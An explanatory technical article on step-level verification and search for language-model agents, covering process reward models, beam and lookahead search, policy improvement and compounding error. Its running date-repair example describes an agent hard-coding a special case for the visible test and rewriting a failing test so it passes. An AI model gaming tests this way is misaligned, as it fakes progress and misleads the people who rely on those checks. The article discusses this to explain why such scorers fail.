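# Myopic step-level verification and the quality of long trajectories

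## What it means to choose each step by its own score

Step-level selection steers a language model through a task that takes many steps. The model proposes several candidates for its next step, a second model or a program rates them, the first model takes the highest-rated one, and this repeats until the task ends. A step may be a line of mathematical reasoning, a command typed into a terminal or a short sequence of robot movements. A trajectory is the whole sequence from the task to the final result, including any responses from the environment. The model that proposes the steps is the base policy (π), and the model or program that rates them is the step scorer.

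The method is a form of test-time scaling, which spends extra computation while a model works on a task rather than during training. Selection is myopic when the score describes only the step itself and leaves out what follows from it. Steps that score better in this way do not necessarily add up to a better trajectory. Whether myopic selection helps depends on what the score measures, how the search uses it and how long the task runs.

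### One small repair

Suppose a software library has a function that counts the days between two dates but goes wrong whenever the interval contains 29 February. One visible test fails. An agent, meaning a language model that issues commands and receives their output, has to repair the function so that it also passes a larger set of hidden tests. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) formalizes such work in the usual way: at each step the agent receives the terminal output and picks one action, such as inspecting a file or running a test, based on the entire history so far.

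Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, add a selection step to agents of this kind. A generator model samples N candidate commands from the same history. A selector model receives the transcript and the candidates, but not the generator's private reasoning. It is instructed to pick the candidate most likely to make "correct, genuine progress toward completing the task", and it returns that candidate's number. Only that command runs, and its output joins the history. The generator then samples again, and the process repeats until the agent submits its work, runs out of time or fills its context (the amount of text the model can take in).

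Suppose the base policy proposes four commands equally often at the start of the date repair. It may run the failing test and read the error, or open the README for a general description of the library. It may also try to open a source file but mistype the name, or insert a special case that returns the expected number for only the two dates in the failing test. Which step is best?

### Valid steps and valuable steps

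A step is correct if it is valid in itself, whatever comes next. Opening the README is a correct step because the command runs, returns text and damages nothing, but it doesn't advance the repair. A scorer that checks only validity could approve a command like this twenty times in a row.

Value is a different quantity. V(s) is the expected final result from a state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected final result after taking step a in that state, in both cases under a stated way of continuing. If the result is simply success or failure, both are probabilities of success. Their difference, Q − V, is the step's advantage. Say that the base policy, left alone, completes four date repairs in ten, so that V is 0.40, and that a wasted turn costs nothing. The candidates might then look like this:

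| Candidate | Valid in itself? | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the failing test | Yes | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| Open the README | Yes | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mistype a file name | No | 0.40 | 0 |
| Insert the special case | Yes, and the visible test now passes | 0.15 | −0.25 |

A step's validity does not determine its value. The typo is an error, but it does no harm because the agent gets an error message and tries again. The special case runs without errors and makes the failing test pass, but it also makes a real repair less likely. A scorer that rewards passing the test would choose the special case.

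*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem similar to the README one, which arose while OpenAI researchers were collecting human judgements of mathematical reasoning. They told labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct and reasonable, and positive only if it also moved toward the solution. In an early phase, each solution continued from a positive candidate step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Many solutions then became very long runs of sensible neutral steps that made hardly any progress toward an answer. When the researchers later ranked finished solutions, the choice to count neutral steps as good or bad changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, presumably because a detour matters less once the solution has got past it.

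Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, conclude that a step's reward should measure its advantage rather than its correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even mistaken steps to reach the right answer. They also show why the words "under a stated way of continuing" matter. If a very capable model takes over after a step that merely restates the question, it succeeds with or without that step, so Q is high even though the step contributed nothing. Likewise, an expert programmer taking over the date repair would raise all four values in the table to nearly 1, and the scores would no longer distinguish the steps.

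*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) uses an even more forgiving definition of value, in which a state has value 1 if any continuation leads to a correct solution. If this definition is applied to the repair, with a grader that checks only the final program, even the special case keeps full value, since the agent could delete it later. The definition is sound, but it is little help in predicting what this particular agent will do.

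### Where process reward models came from

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained an early PRM on grade-school problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 labelled steps, and the model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. For comparison, the researchers also trained an outcome-supervised reward model, for which every step was labelled by whether the final answer was correct.

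Choosing steps by the outcome-trained score maximises the estimated chance of eventually reaching the right answer, while choosing by the process-trained score typically minimises the chance of making a mistake right now. The process-trained model was therefore the more myopic of the two. It was not wholly myopic, because the annotators' definition of a major mistake included any step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the solution. This definition penalised steps that led to dead ends but not harmless detours.

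Lightman and colleagues then scaled up the human labelling and released PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Collecting that many human labels is expensive, so later work often used rollouts instead. The base policy completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of correct endings becomes the label. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained their PRM this way and noted that its scores estimate value for the base policy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. The name "process reward model" therefore covers both models that score correctness and models that score value, and a result about one kind may not carry over to the other.

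### What each search keeps and throws away

Step-level selection, also called greedy search or turn-level best-of-N, scores the candidate steps before any of them run, then runs only the one with the highest score. If the scores were the exact Q-values of the base policy, a classical theorem guarantees that this method would do at least as well on average as the base policy alone. The search never goes back to an earlier step, so if it selects the special case, the agent can remove it later only by proposing a new step that does so.

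Beam search keeps several partial repairs instead of committing to one. At each depth, it samples candidate steps from each repair, scores all the extended repairs together and keeps the best few. If it keeps only one, it is greedy search. Because repairs from different states are ranked together, a harmful step from a strong state can rank above a helpful step from a weaker one. In an example from Setlur and colleagues with a beam of two, ranking by Q keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a search has pruned every path to a correct completion, no amount of later computation can recover it. Pruning is safe only when a check rejects nothing but hopeless states, which learned scorers generally can't guarantee.

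Lookahead search continues for one or more further steps after each candidate step and judges the candidate by the results. After three more commands, the agent may have tried other dates, and the special case no longer looks like a good choice. The search can run the further steps in real copies of the environment or use a model to predict them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists systems that use prediction, including WebDreamer, which simulates one step ahead, and SimuRA, which simulates several.

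The term "1-step lookahead" can be misleading. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) uses it for a procedure that samples several commands, estimates Q for each with a learned critic and runs the highest-scoring one, without simulating their outcomes. This usage is accepted in reinforcement learning, where Q already accounts for future rewards, but the procedure is step-level selection with a learned value, and any foresight comes from the critic's training.

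Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial repairs over many passes. Each pass walks down the tree to a promising state, adds a new step, lets the base policy continue to the end, and carries the final score back up the path. A common rule for the walk picks the step a from state z with the largest

Q(z, a) + c √( log n(z) / n(z, a) ),

where Q is here the average score of earlier passes through that step, n counts visits and c sets the appetite for exploration. The square root grows for steps that the search has neglected, so a poor early score does not bury a step for good.

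Trajectory-level selection, or ordinary best-of-N, lets the base policy produce N complete repairs, then picks one without changing any of them. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) splits the success of such methods into two factors, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) and the quality of the final choice.

The costs differ a good deal. Assume that every repair takes 20 steps, that each sampling round yields four candidates, that the beam keeps four repairs and scores commands before they run, that lookahead simulates three further steps, and that the tree search makes 50 passes and adds one step in each:

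| Method | What it scores | Commands generated | Commands run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Step-level selection | Each candidate command | 80 | 20 |
| Trajectory-level selection | Four finished repairs | 80 | 80 |
| Beam search | Partial repairs | 308 | 80 |
| Lookahead search | The state three steps later | Up to 320 | Up to 320, or predictions instead |
| Monte Carlo tree search | The ends of simulated repairs | Up to 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |

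Running commands is often the main obstacle to tree search and trajectory-level selection. Tree search has to return to earlier states, and Zainullina and colleagues explain that this is hard in a software container because saved copies do not reliably preserve background processes and shared memory, while replaying the commands from the start is slow and may end in a different state. Trajectory-level selection needs only fresh copies of the environment, but Bhandari and colleagues observe that an agent working on someone's own computer has no spare copies of it.

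Step-level selection avoids this problem but generates more text. In the experiments of Bhandari and colleagues, with four or eight candidates, the two models together wrote between 3.6 and 8.7 times as much as the generator alone. Zainullina and colleagues expect little extra expense, since an agent's cost comes mostly from the text it reads. That is fair for the generator, but a separate selector must also read the transcript at every turn, and the multiples above include only output.

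### Why length matters

Suppose that each step of a repair is right with probability 0.95 and that a single wrong step ruins the result. A twenty-step repair then succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and a fifty-step repair with probability 8%. If each step is right with probability 0.99, those figures rise to 82% and 61%. Much of the appeal of step-level selection is that a scorer that removed four errors in five would raise per-step accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 and so more than double the success rate at twenty steps.

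The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers, and neither assumption holds for the date repair. Zainullina and colleagues, who give the same calculation at 80% per step, add that the decline depends on the model's ability to correct itself. If the agent notices and undoes half of its errors without needing extra steps, 95% reliability is effectively 97.5%, and success rises from 36% to 60% at twenty steps and from 8% to 28% at fifty. Dependence between errors has the opposite effect, because an agent that has misdiagnosed the bug will probably choose its next edits badly too. Compounding error is the growth of failure with trajectory length as early mistakes spoil later steps. A scorer's own errors can accumulate in a similar way.

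One mechanism behind it is distribution drift, in which a trajectory moves into states unlike those on which the policy or the scorer was trained. After several confused edits, the date function may resemble nothing in the training data, and scores there deserve less trust. A mismatch can also exist from the first step. Snell and colleagues used a PRM trained on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, to score solutions from PaLM 2. Even plain best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's errors, and they suspected that the difference between the two models' solutions was the cause.

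Over-optimisation is selection so strong that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, and it can happen without drift. Every imperfect scorer overrates some candidates. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives fluent but incorrect reasoning as a typical case. A larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated candidate, and choosing the highest score selects it. Suppose that late in the date repair, the base policy proposes rewriting the failing test so that it passes one time in fifty. A pool of four candidates includes that command 8% of the time, and a pool of forty includes it 55% of the time. A scorer that checks only whether the test passes will rank it at the top.

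## Proofs about when the best next step leads to the best path

The guarantee for step-level selection by exact Q-values comes from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning with a short proof.

Let π′ be the policy that always takes the step with the highest Q under the base policy π. The value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the steps that π might take from s, and the highest Q is at least that average. So an agent that takes the highest-Q step once and then follows π has an expected result of at least V(s). If it takes the highest-Q step twice before following π, the same comparison at the second state shows that the second choice can't lower the expected result. Repeating this argument until the task ends shows that π′ does at least as well as π from every state.

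In the date repair, taking the best command raises the expectation from 0.40 to 0.65, and later choices by Q start from there.

A language model has too many possible next steps to list, so in practice a selector chooses among N samples. The argument still holds, because the best of N samples is on average at least as good as a single sample, but the improvement is smaller. Four independent draws from the commands in the date repair include the most useful one 68% of the time, and the best Q in the pool averages 0.57 rather than 0.65.

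### How good an imperfect selector has to be

Many selectors pick a candidate without estimating Q, so Bhandari and colleagues ask how good those choices must be. They consider the policy π_N, which samples N candidates and takes the one the selector picks. They prove that π_N does at least as well as π if the advantage of the selected steps, averaged over the states that π_N visits, is non-negative. This condition is weaker than the classical one, which requires a non-negative advantage at every state.

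The proof rests on the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. For a task that ends in success or failure, it takes a simple form:

success rate of π_N − success rate of π = expected sum of the advantages of the steps that π_N takes,

where π determines the advantages. Since each advantage is Q − V, adding them along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final result minus the value at the start. Bhandari and colleagues prove a version with discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Both versions are equalities, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient: if the average advantage is negative, selection makes the agent worse.

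They also split the average advantage into two parts. The sampling gain is how much the best of the N candidates beats the base policy's average, and the selection error is how far the chosen candidate falls short of that best one. Selection helps when the gain exceeds the error. At the start of the date repair, the gain from four samples is 0.17. A selector that chose at random would have an average error of the same size, so the expected result would stay at 0.40. One that chose the special case whenever it was among the candidates, and otherwise chose at random, would have an error of 0.31 and lower the expected result to about 0.26. Mistakenly preferring the mistyped file name to the README doesn't add to the error, because both have the same Q.

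The condition concerns the states that the selecting agent visits, so it is harder to check than it looks. Suppose researchers test a selector on transcripts of the base policy and find that its choices gain 0.02 per step. When the selector chooses the steps, the agent runs different commands and reaches states that were rare in those transcripts. A single choice there that loses 0.30 cancels the gain from fifteen ordinary steps.

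The result also uses a modest baseline, the base policy alone, so it leaves open whether the same computation would have achieved more if used for several complete attempts. The average advantage cannot be inferred from a selector's answers. Measuring it requires rollouts of the base policy or a direct comparison of success rates with and without selection, which Bhandari and colleagues' terminal-agent experiments provide.

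### Steps A and B

Different kinds of score can rank the same steps differently. For example, a task might begin with a choice between steps A and B. A scorer trained to judge correctness gives A 0.9 and B 0.6. The base policy picks each step half the time, then succeeds 20% of the time after A and 50% after B, so its overall success rate is 35%.

Suppose A leads to five continuations that look equally sound, but exactly one works, and the base policy picks among them at random. After B, success depends on something outside the agent's control that has a 50% chance of happening, such as a remote server responding. Perfect play therefore always succeeds after A but only half the time after B.

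| How the agent chooses | First step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no selection | A or B | 35% |
| Highest correctness score | A | 20% |
| Highest Q under the base policy | B | 50% |
| Highest value under perfect play | A | 100% |

Choosing steps by correctness does worse here than not choosing at all. The scorer may well be right that A is the sounder step, but the base policy rarely makes good use of it, so A's advantage under that policy is −0.15. The scorer can't help with the next choice either, because all five continuations look equally sound.

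Choosing by Q gives the improvement that the theorem guarantees, from 35% to 50%, but still misses the better path, which starts with A. A's Q value is only 0.20 because Q is calculated with the base policy making the next choice. The selecting agent would make that choice by Q too, and would pick the one continuation that works. Only the optimal value, the expected result under perfect play, reflects how good A is.

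Estimating new Q-values from rollouts of the improved policy would fix this, because A would then score 1 and B 0.50. Repeating evaluation and improvement is called policy iteration, and much of reinforcement learning consists of it.

In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) consider tasks in which every step has a fixed effect, the possible paths form a tree, and the ending is either right or wrong. They prove that an agent can act optimally in such tasks by always taking the step with the highest Q under a policy that picks steps uniformly at random. A Q above zero means that at least one continuation succeeds. An agent that starts with some chance of success can therefore always choose a step that keeps success possible, so its last step leads to success.

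The same reasoning applies to any base policy with some chance of success, as long as the agent can choose among all available steps. If B's 50% came from two continuations, one of which always worked, an agent choosing by Q would take B, then the working continuation, and succeed every time. Written mathematics has this structure, because a step only adds text and the answer is right or wrong. Bhandari and colleagues also treat terminal work as deterministic, but note exceptions such as background processes.

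With partial credit, the result can fail even without chance. Suppose every continuation from B earns half marks, while one in five continuations from A earns full marks and the rest earn nothing. Q is again higher for B (0.50 versus 0.20), so the agent again misses the best path.

The theorem also requires exact values. Consider a task of twenty steps with four options at each and a single correct path. Under random play, the right first step has a Q of 1 in 4¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion. That value is above zero, as the proof requires, but no realistic number of rollouts would distinguish it from zero.

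### Environments that defeat a local score

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, define a score as any number attached to a state and a step, without assuming that it predicts later results. They prove three propositions, each by constructing a deterministic environment.

The first concerns greedy selection. Take any score that rates step a above step b in some state. Suppose neither step gives a reward, and each leads to a state with only one available step. That next step gives a reward of 0 after a and M after b. Greedy selection chooses a and earns 0, while the best path earns M, which can be arbitrarily large. The special case in the date repair has much the same structure.

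For the second proposition, suppose a beam search keeps B partial trajectories and ranks them by their accumulated scores. The first state offers one good step with a score of 0 and B + 1 decoys, each with a score of 1. The beam fills up with decoys, and the search discards the good path before any reward appears. A wider beam doesn't prevent this, because the environment can contain more decoys. In the date repair, five slightly different special cases would push the good step out of a beam of four.

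The third proposition uses the first environment again, but the agent now simulates each candidate step along with the step that follows it. The totals are 0 for a and M for b, so the agent chooses b. Wang and colleagues conclude that even one-step lookahead can reach the optimum where greedy and beam search on step-level scores earn nothing.

The proposition holds if "one-step" lookahead means one step beyond the candidate, because the proof adds the candidate's reward to the reward for the step after it. In their later analysis of deeper lookahead, Wang and colleagues count the candidate as the first step. Under that count, one-step lookahead covers only the candidate, so both options get zero reward and the method fails in the environment meant to show its strength.

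These are worst-case results, so they show that bad environments exist but not how common they are. The first proposition fixes the score, then constructs the environment using knowledge of which step scores higher. Swapping the two rewards would make the same greedy policy optimal.

A score that estimated value would change with the swap. In the original environment, Q is 0 for a and M for b, so greedy selection by Q takes b and earns the maximum. The propositions are therefore consistent with the policy improvement theorem, since they describe what can happen when its main premise, that the score measures value, doesn't hold. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that better local reasoning and wider step-wise search are "insufficient for reliable long-horizon planning". This follows for scores that ignore the future, but not for step-level selection in general, because a score can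 account for later rewards even when the search doesn't look ahead. Their experiments on graphs are relevant to how often real scores lead to such traps.

The constructions show that using a misleading score can be worse than using no score. A policy choosing randomly between a and b would earn M/2 on average, while the greedy policy earns nothing. Four complete attempts by the random policy would include the good path 94% of the time, and a reliable check at the end would find it.

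Lookahead has a worst case of its own. Wang and colleagues build a chain of junctions, each with a good path and a decoy. The good path pays R, but only one step after a simulation of depth k stops, and the decoy never pays. The simulation returns zero for both, the local score breaks the tie, and it favours the decoy. Over a task of H steps, the agent loses

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 steps, lookahead of depth 1 misses ten rewards, depth 3 misses five and depth 9 still misses two.

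Tasks that give a single result at the end are harder still. If a date repair takes twenty commands, a search that simulates three commands beyond each candidate doesn't reach the hidden tests until it chooses the seventeenth command. Before that, it needs some estimate of what would happen after the simulated commands.

### The effective horizon

One crude estimate comes from finishing the task at random many times and averaging the results. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) base a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy, on this idea. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence, it plays randomly to the end m times and averages the total rewards. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next decision.

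If A is the number of available actions, the algorithm's cost grows as A^k × m. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as a single power of A and define the effective horizon as

H = k + log_A m,

using the k that makes H smallest, and for that k the fewest rollouts that give the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With four actions, k = 1 and m = 16, the effective horizon is 3. The rollouts then cost as much as planning exhaustively for two further actions.

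The effective horizon can be far shorter than the task. In the first 50 moves of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound on the experience needed to solve a game of that length with three actions is about 10²⁵ moves, but two standard learning algorithms solved this one in fewer than 1.5 million.

The effective horizon depends on how much a good step improves the results of the mediocre play that follows, so delayed reward alone does not make it long. Suppose each right action earns a point, but the environment awards all the points at the end. Lookahead that stops earlier finds no reward, but random rollouts reach the end and score higher on average after a right action than after a wrong one, so the effective horizon stays short. If instead only one complete sequence of actions earns anything, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is roughly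 the full length of the task.

The partial-credit version of A and B fits this framework. With k = 1, the algorithm compares averages of 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B, and takes B. With k = 2, it tries A with each of its five continuations, finds the one that earns full marks, and takes A. Searching exhaustively over one more action corrects the error caused by assuming random play at the second choice.

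Laidlaw and colleagues then asked how often k = 1 is enough. They assembled 155 deterministic environments from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds, and listed every state in each to compute exact Q-values. In 104 of the 155, always taking the action with the highest Q-value under a random policy was optimal. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

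The finding does not depend entirely on determinism. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each move that the environment would repeat the previous action. The greedy rule still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the altered environments. Many of the others needed only a short exhaustive search before the random play.

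This is good evidence that the traps in worst-case proofs are not typical of sequential tasks, but it only partly applies to language models. The original environments have between 3 and 18 actions, all available to the agent, and the greedy test used exact Q-values. A language model's next step may be any paragraph or command, and its selector chooses among only a handful. However, a trained base policy succeeds far more often than random play, so its rollouts are more informative. The number of rollouts needed also depends on the gap between the best step and its rivals, roughly as one over the gap squared. A gap of 0.25, as in the date repair, requires on the order of 16 rollouts per candidate, and a gap of 0.01 requires 10,000.

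### Scoring progress

When all the candidates start from the same state, ranking them by advantage gives the same order as ranking them by Q, because the advantage subtracts the same V from each. Scoring steps by progress, as Setlur and colleagues propose, therefore doesn't change which step greedy selection picks if the values are accurate and computed under the same policy. It matters when a beam search compares steps from different states, or when a training method adds up rewards along a trajectory.

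*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, in training, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal reward for steps, while using Q-values as rewards can lead to worse results. Because of the cancellation in the performance difference lemma, the advantages along a trajectory sum to the final result minus a constant, so the trajectory with the highest total advantage also has the best result. Q-values do not cancel this way, so an agent that opens the README twenty times collects 20 × 0.40 = 8 points of Q without repairing anything, while a successful repair in five commands collects at most 5. Correctness scores have the same defect. With advantages as the reward, opening the README earns zero every time.

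The total must cover the whole trajectory, though. In the example with the coin flip, A has an advantage of −0.15, but the right continuation then adds 0.80, for a total of 0.65. B starts with +0.15 and adds nothing on average after that. A therefore has the higher total, but an agent that greedily picks the step with the most immediate progress chooses B, which is the same mistake an agent makes when it picks by Q.

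In beam search, Setlur and colleagues use both quantities. They score each candidate by

Q(s, a) + α × advantage(s, a),

where Q comes from the base policy, the advantage comes from a separate policy called the prover, and α sets the weight of progress. The first term favours partial solutions that are already promising. The second gives credit to a step that has improved a weaker one, so the search is less likely to fill its beam with continuations of a single early favourite.

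A good prover need not be stronger than the base policy, but it must distinguish between the base policy's steps. If the base policy nearly always fails, its own advantages are close to zero everywhere and carry little information. One remedy is a prover that makes K attempts from each state and keeps the best. If the base policy succeeds with probability Q after a step, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. With K = 4, success rates of 0.05 and 0.10 become 0.19 and 0.34, which triples the gap. But with K = 32, rates of 0.20 and 0.50 both become nearly 1, so the gap almost disappears. Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a training update improves the base policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the base policy's steps, and falls when the prover's advantages and the base policy's differ too much on which steps are good.

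The experiments used MATH, a set of competition math problems, and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with a trained outcome scorer. The savings in computation are less clear, because the figure in the abstract is 1.5 to 5 times, while the detailed results give 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest, measured by the computation needed to match best-of-128.

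That comparison changes both the search method and the score. In a more telling test, which kept beam search but removed the progress term from the score, the combined score was eight times as efficient as Q alone. The choice of prover also mattered. For the smallest model, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as the prover than with itself. All of these searches used the outcome score to choose among the finished solutions, so the gains come from combining progress scoring with a final selection among whole trajectories.

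## Proofs about how scoring errors grow with length

The guarantee for choosing steps by Q assumes accurate values, but every trained scorer makes errors. The basic results on how such errors grow with length come from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions.

### Copying an expert

Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) starts from the fact that a learned policy influences its own future inputs. Suppose a program learns to steer a car in a racing game by copying an expert's laps. The expert stays near the middle of the road, so the training data contains few views from the verge. Once the program drifts there, it is more likely to make another mistake.

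Say that the program disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and that each of the T steps costs between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins every step that follows. A mistake at the first step then costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on, which adds up to roughly εT²/2. The theorem gives the upper bound

expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε,

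and there are tasks in which the cost really does grow with the square of the length. If ε is 0.001 and the learner never recovers, it makes 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also prove that the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They consider runs in which the learner acts for a while and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes a single decision, which adds at most u, and only when the learner gets that decision wrong. After T such moves, the learner is acting alone.

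This bound is linear in T only if u stays small as tasks get longer. If the expert can always recover from a mistake with an added loss of 3, then 200 steps with ε at 0.001 add at most 0.6. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. Even if the expert can recover, the learner also has to know what to do after a mistake, and demonstrations without mistakes don't show this.

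Ross and colleagues propose a training method, DAgger, that fills this gap. It runs the current policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to T when the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert.

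### Where selection takes the agent

A step scorer trained on the base policy's trajectories has a similar problem, with the base policy in the expert's place. But while the copying program leaves familiar states by mistake, an agent that uses the scorer to select steps leaves them even when the scorer is right, because selection is meant to make it behave differently from the base policy.

Suppose the base policy makes a quick patch rather than a deeper change half the time, and the scorer always scores the patch higher. With four candidates to choose from, the selecting agent makes a patch 15 times in 16. The base policy makes ten patches in a row in one of 1,024 trajectories, while the selecting agent does so in 52% of them. Suppose also that the scorer is off by 0.5 after ten patches in a row and exact in every other state at that depth. Its average error at that depth is then 0.0005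 on the base policy's trajectories and 0.26 on the selecting agent's.

Selecting from N candidates can make any given step up to N times as likely, so it can make reaching a particular state after t steps up to N^t times as likely. A low average error in training therefore gives less protection as t grows.

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct an extreme case. For strings of length 40, the base policy writes zeros and ones at random. A string of twenty zeros followed by one secret sequence of twenty symbols earns full reward, and any other string that starts with twenty zeros earns about a millionth as much. The scorer is exact for the first half. In the second half, it gives every continuation of the twenty zeros the same tiny score, so the scores contain no information about the secret sequence.

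The base policy writes twenty zeros in a row about once in a million attempts, so the scorer's average relative error on base-policy strings is at most about one in a million. But an agent that follows the scores writes twenty zeros and then has to guess among a million sequences, and no better way of using the same scores would help.

A version of DAgger for scorers would run the selecting agent, start base-policy rollouts from the states it visits, and retrain the scorer on the results, which would replace the expert's answers. The retrained scorer would lead the agent to new states, so the process would have to repeat.

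### A 10% bias

Errors can also build up when the scorer is nearly right everywhere. To show this, Rohatgi and colleagues study sampling rather than picking the top candidate. When the reward is simply success or failure, their target is the distribution of the base policy's successful attempts. Generating complete attempts until one succeeds gives exactly this distribution but can take exponentially many attempts.

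Exact values avoid that cost. The sampler draws each next step with probability

π(step) × V(after the step) / V(before the step).

Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values. The product is the base policy's probability of the whole trajectory times the final reward, divided by the value at the start. This is the target distribution. With an imperfect scorer, the sampler uses the estimated value after each candidate step and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The paper calls this action-level rejection sampling, though "value-weighted sampling" is a plainer name.

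In the first example, the base policy writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each step, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. The scorer is exact except that it overrates any string ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. Strings containing *c* still score zero, so the sampler never chooses *c*, but it chooses *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

With a 10% bias, the probability of an a at each step is 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 400 steps, the expected number of a's rises from 200 to about 210. The standard deviation is 10, so the shift is roughly one standard deviation. Over 10,000 steps, the expected number rises from 5,000 to 5,238 and the standard deviation is 50, so the shift is nearly five standard deviations. The shift grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. Someone guessing from a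 single string whether it came from the biased sampler or an exact one would be right about 68% of the time at 400 steps and 99% at 10,000.

Every string is still valid, so the bias distorts the distribution without changing the reward. That is harmless for anyone who needs only one valid string, but it matters for someone who wants varied test cases or relies on many attempts being different. Step-level selection with the same scorer would distort the mix far more, since it would write *a* whenever the pool contained one.

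### Estimates that agree with one another

With exact values, the intermediate scores cancel because the value before a step equals the average of the values after it, weighted by how often the base policy takes each step. The biased scorer breaks this rule. If a valid partial string has true value v, the scorer's ratings of its three continuations average 1.05v, but it rates the string itself at v if it ends in b and at 1.1v if it ends in a. Neither rating equals the average, so the intermediate scores don't cancel, and every step adds a small preference for a.

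Rohatgi and colleagues prove that sampling with a wrong but consistent scorer doesn't amplify its errors as strings get longer. A consistent scorer is the exact value function for a slightly different final reward, and the sampler reproduces the target for that reward, so only errors in the final scores matter. If the final scores are within 10% of the truth, no string's probability can be wrong by more than a factor of 1.21, whether it has 400 symbols or 10,000. The inconsistent scorer makes a 10,000-symbol string with equal numbers of a and b about 85,000 times too rare.

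A consistent scorer couldn't favour a over b by 10% at every step, because the preference would compound. It would have to score 400 a's 1.1⁴⁰⁰ times as high as 400 b's, which is far outside the 10% limit.

One way to guarantee consistent scores is to train a second policy and derive them from the ratio between its probabilities and the base policy's. A network that directly predicts a number for each partial solution isn't guaranteed to be consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why ratio-based scores, or implicit values, have seemed to guide individual steps better than ordinary ones, though implicit values may be harder to learn.

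### A beam with exact values

Beam search can fail even if every value is exact. In another construction by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base policy again writes zeros and ones at random. With a length of 20, the rewards are as follows:

- A string that starts with 0 and has only zeros in its second half earns 1.
- A string that starts with 1 earns 1/512, about 0.002.
- Any other string earns nothing.

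A partial string that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024 throughout the first half, because its second half has that chance of being all zeros. A partial string that starts with 1 has twice that value. The 512 ten-symbol strings that start with 1 fill any beam of up to 512 strings. By the halfway point, the search has dropped every string that could earn the full reward, and it ends with a reward of 0.002.

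This is still slightly more than the base policy's average of 0.0015, as policy improvement guarantees for the greedy case. Value-weighted sampling does far better, because it starts with 0 one time in three, and the exact values then lead it to a reward of 1. Ten independent samples, 200 symbols in total, include a full reward 98% of the time.

The cause, as in the partial-credit version of steps A and B, is that the values assume the base policy will finish the string. Beam search beats sampling on some other tasks, so the example doesn't establish which method is better in general. But it shows that a better scorer of the usual kind, trained on base-policy rollouts, may not fix beam search.

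### A score that arrives one step late

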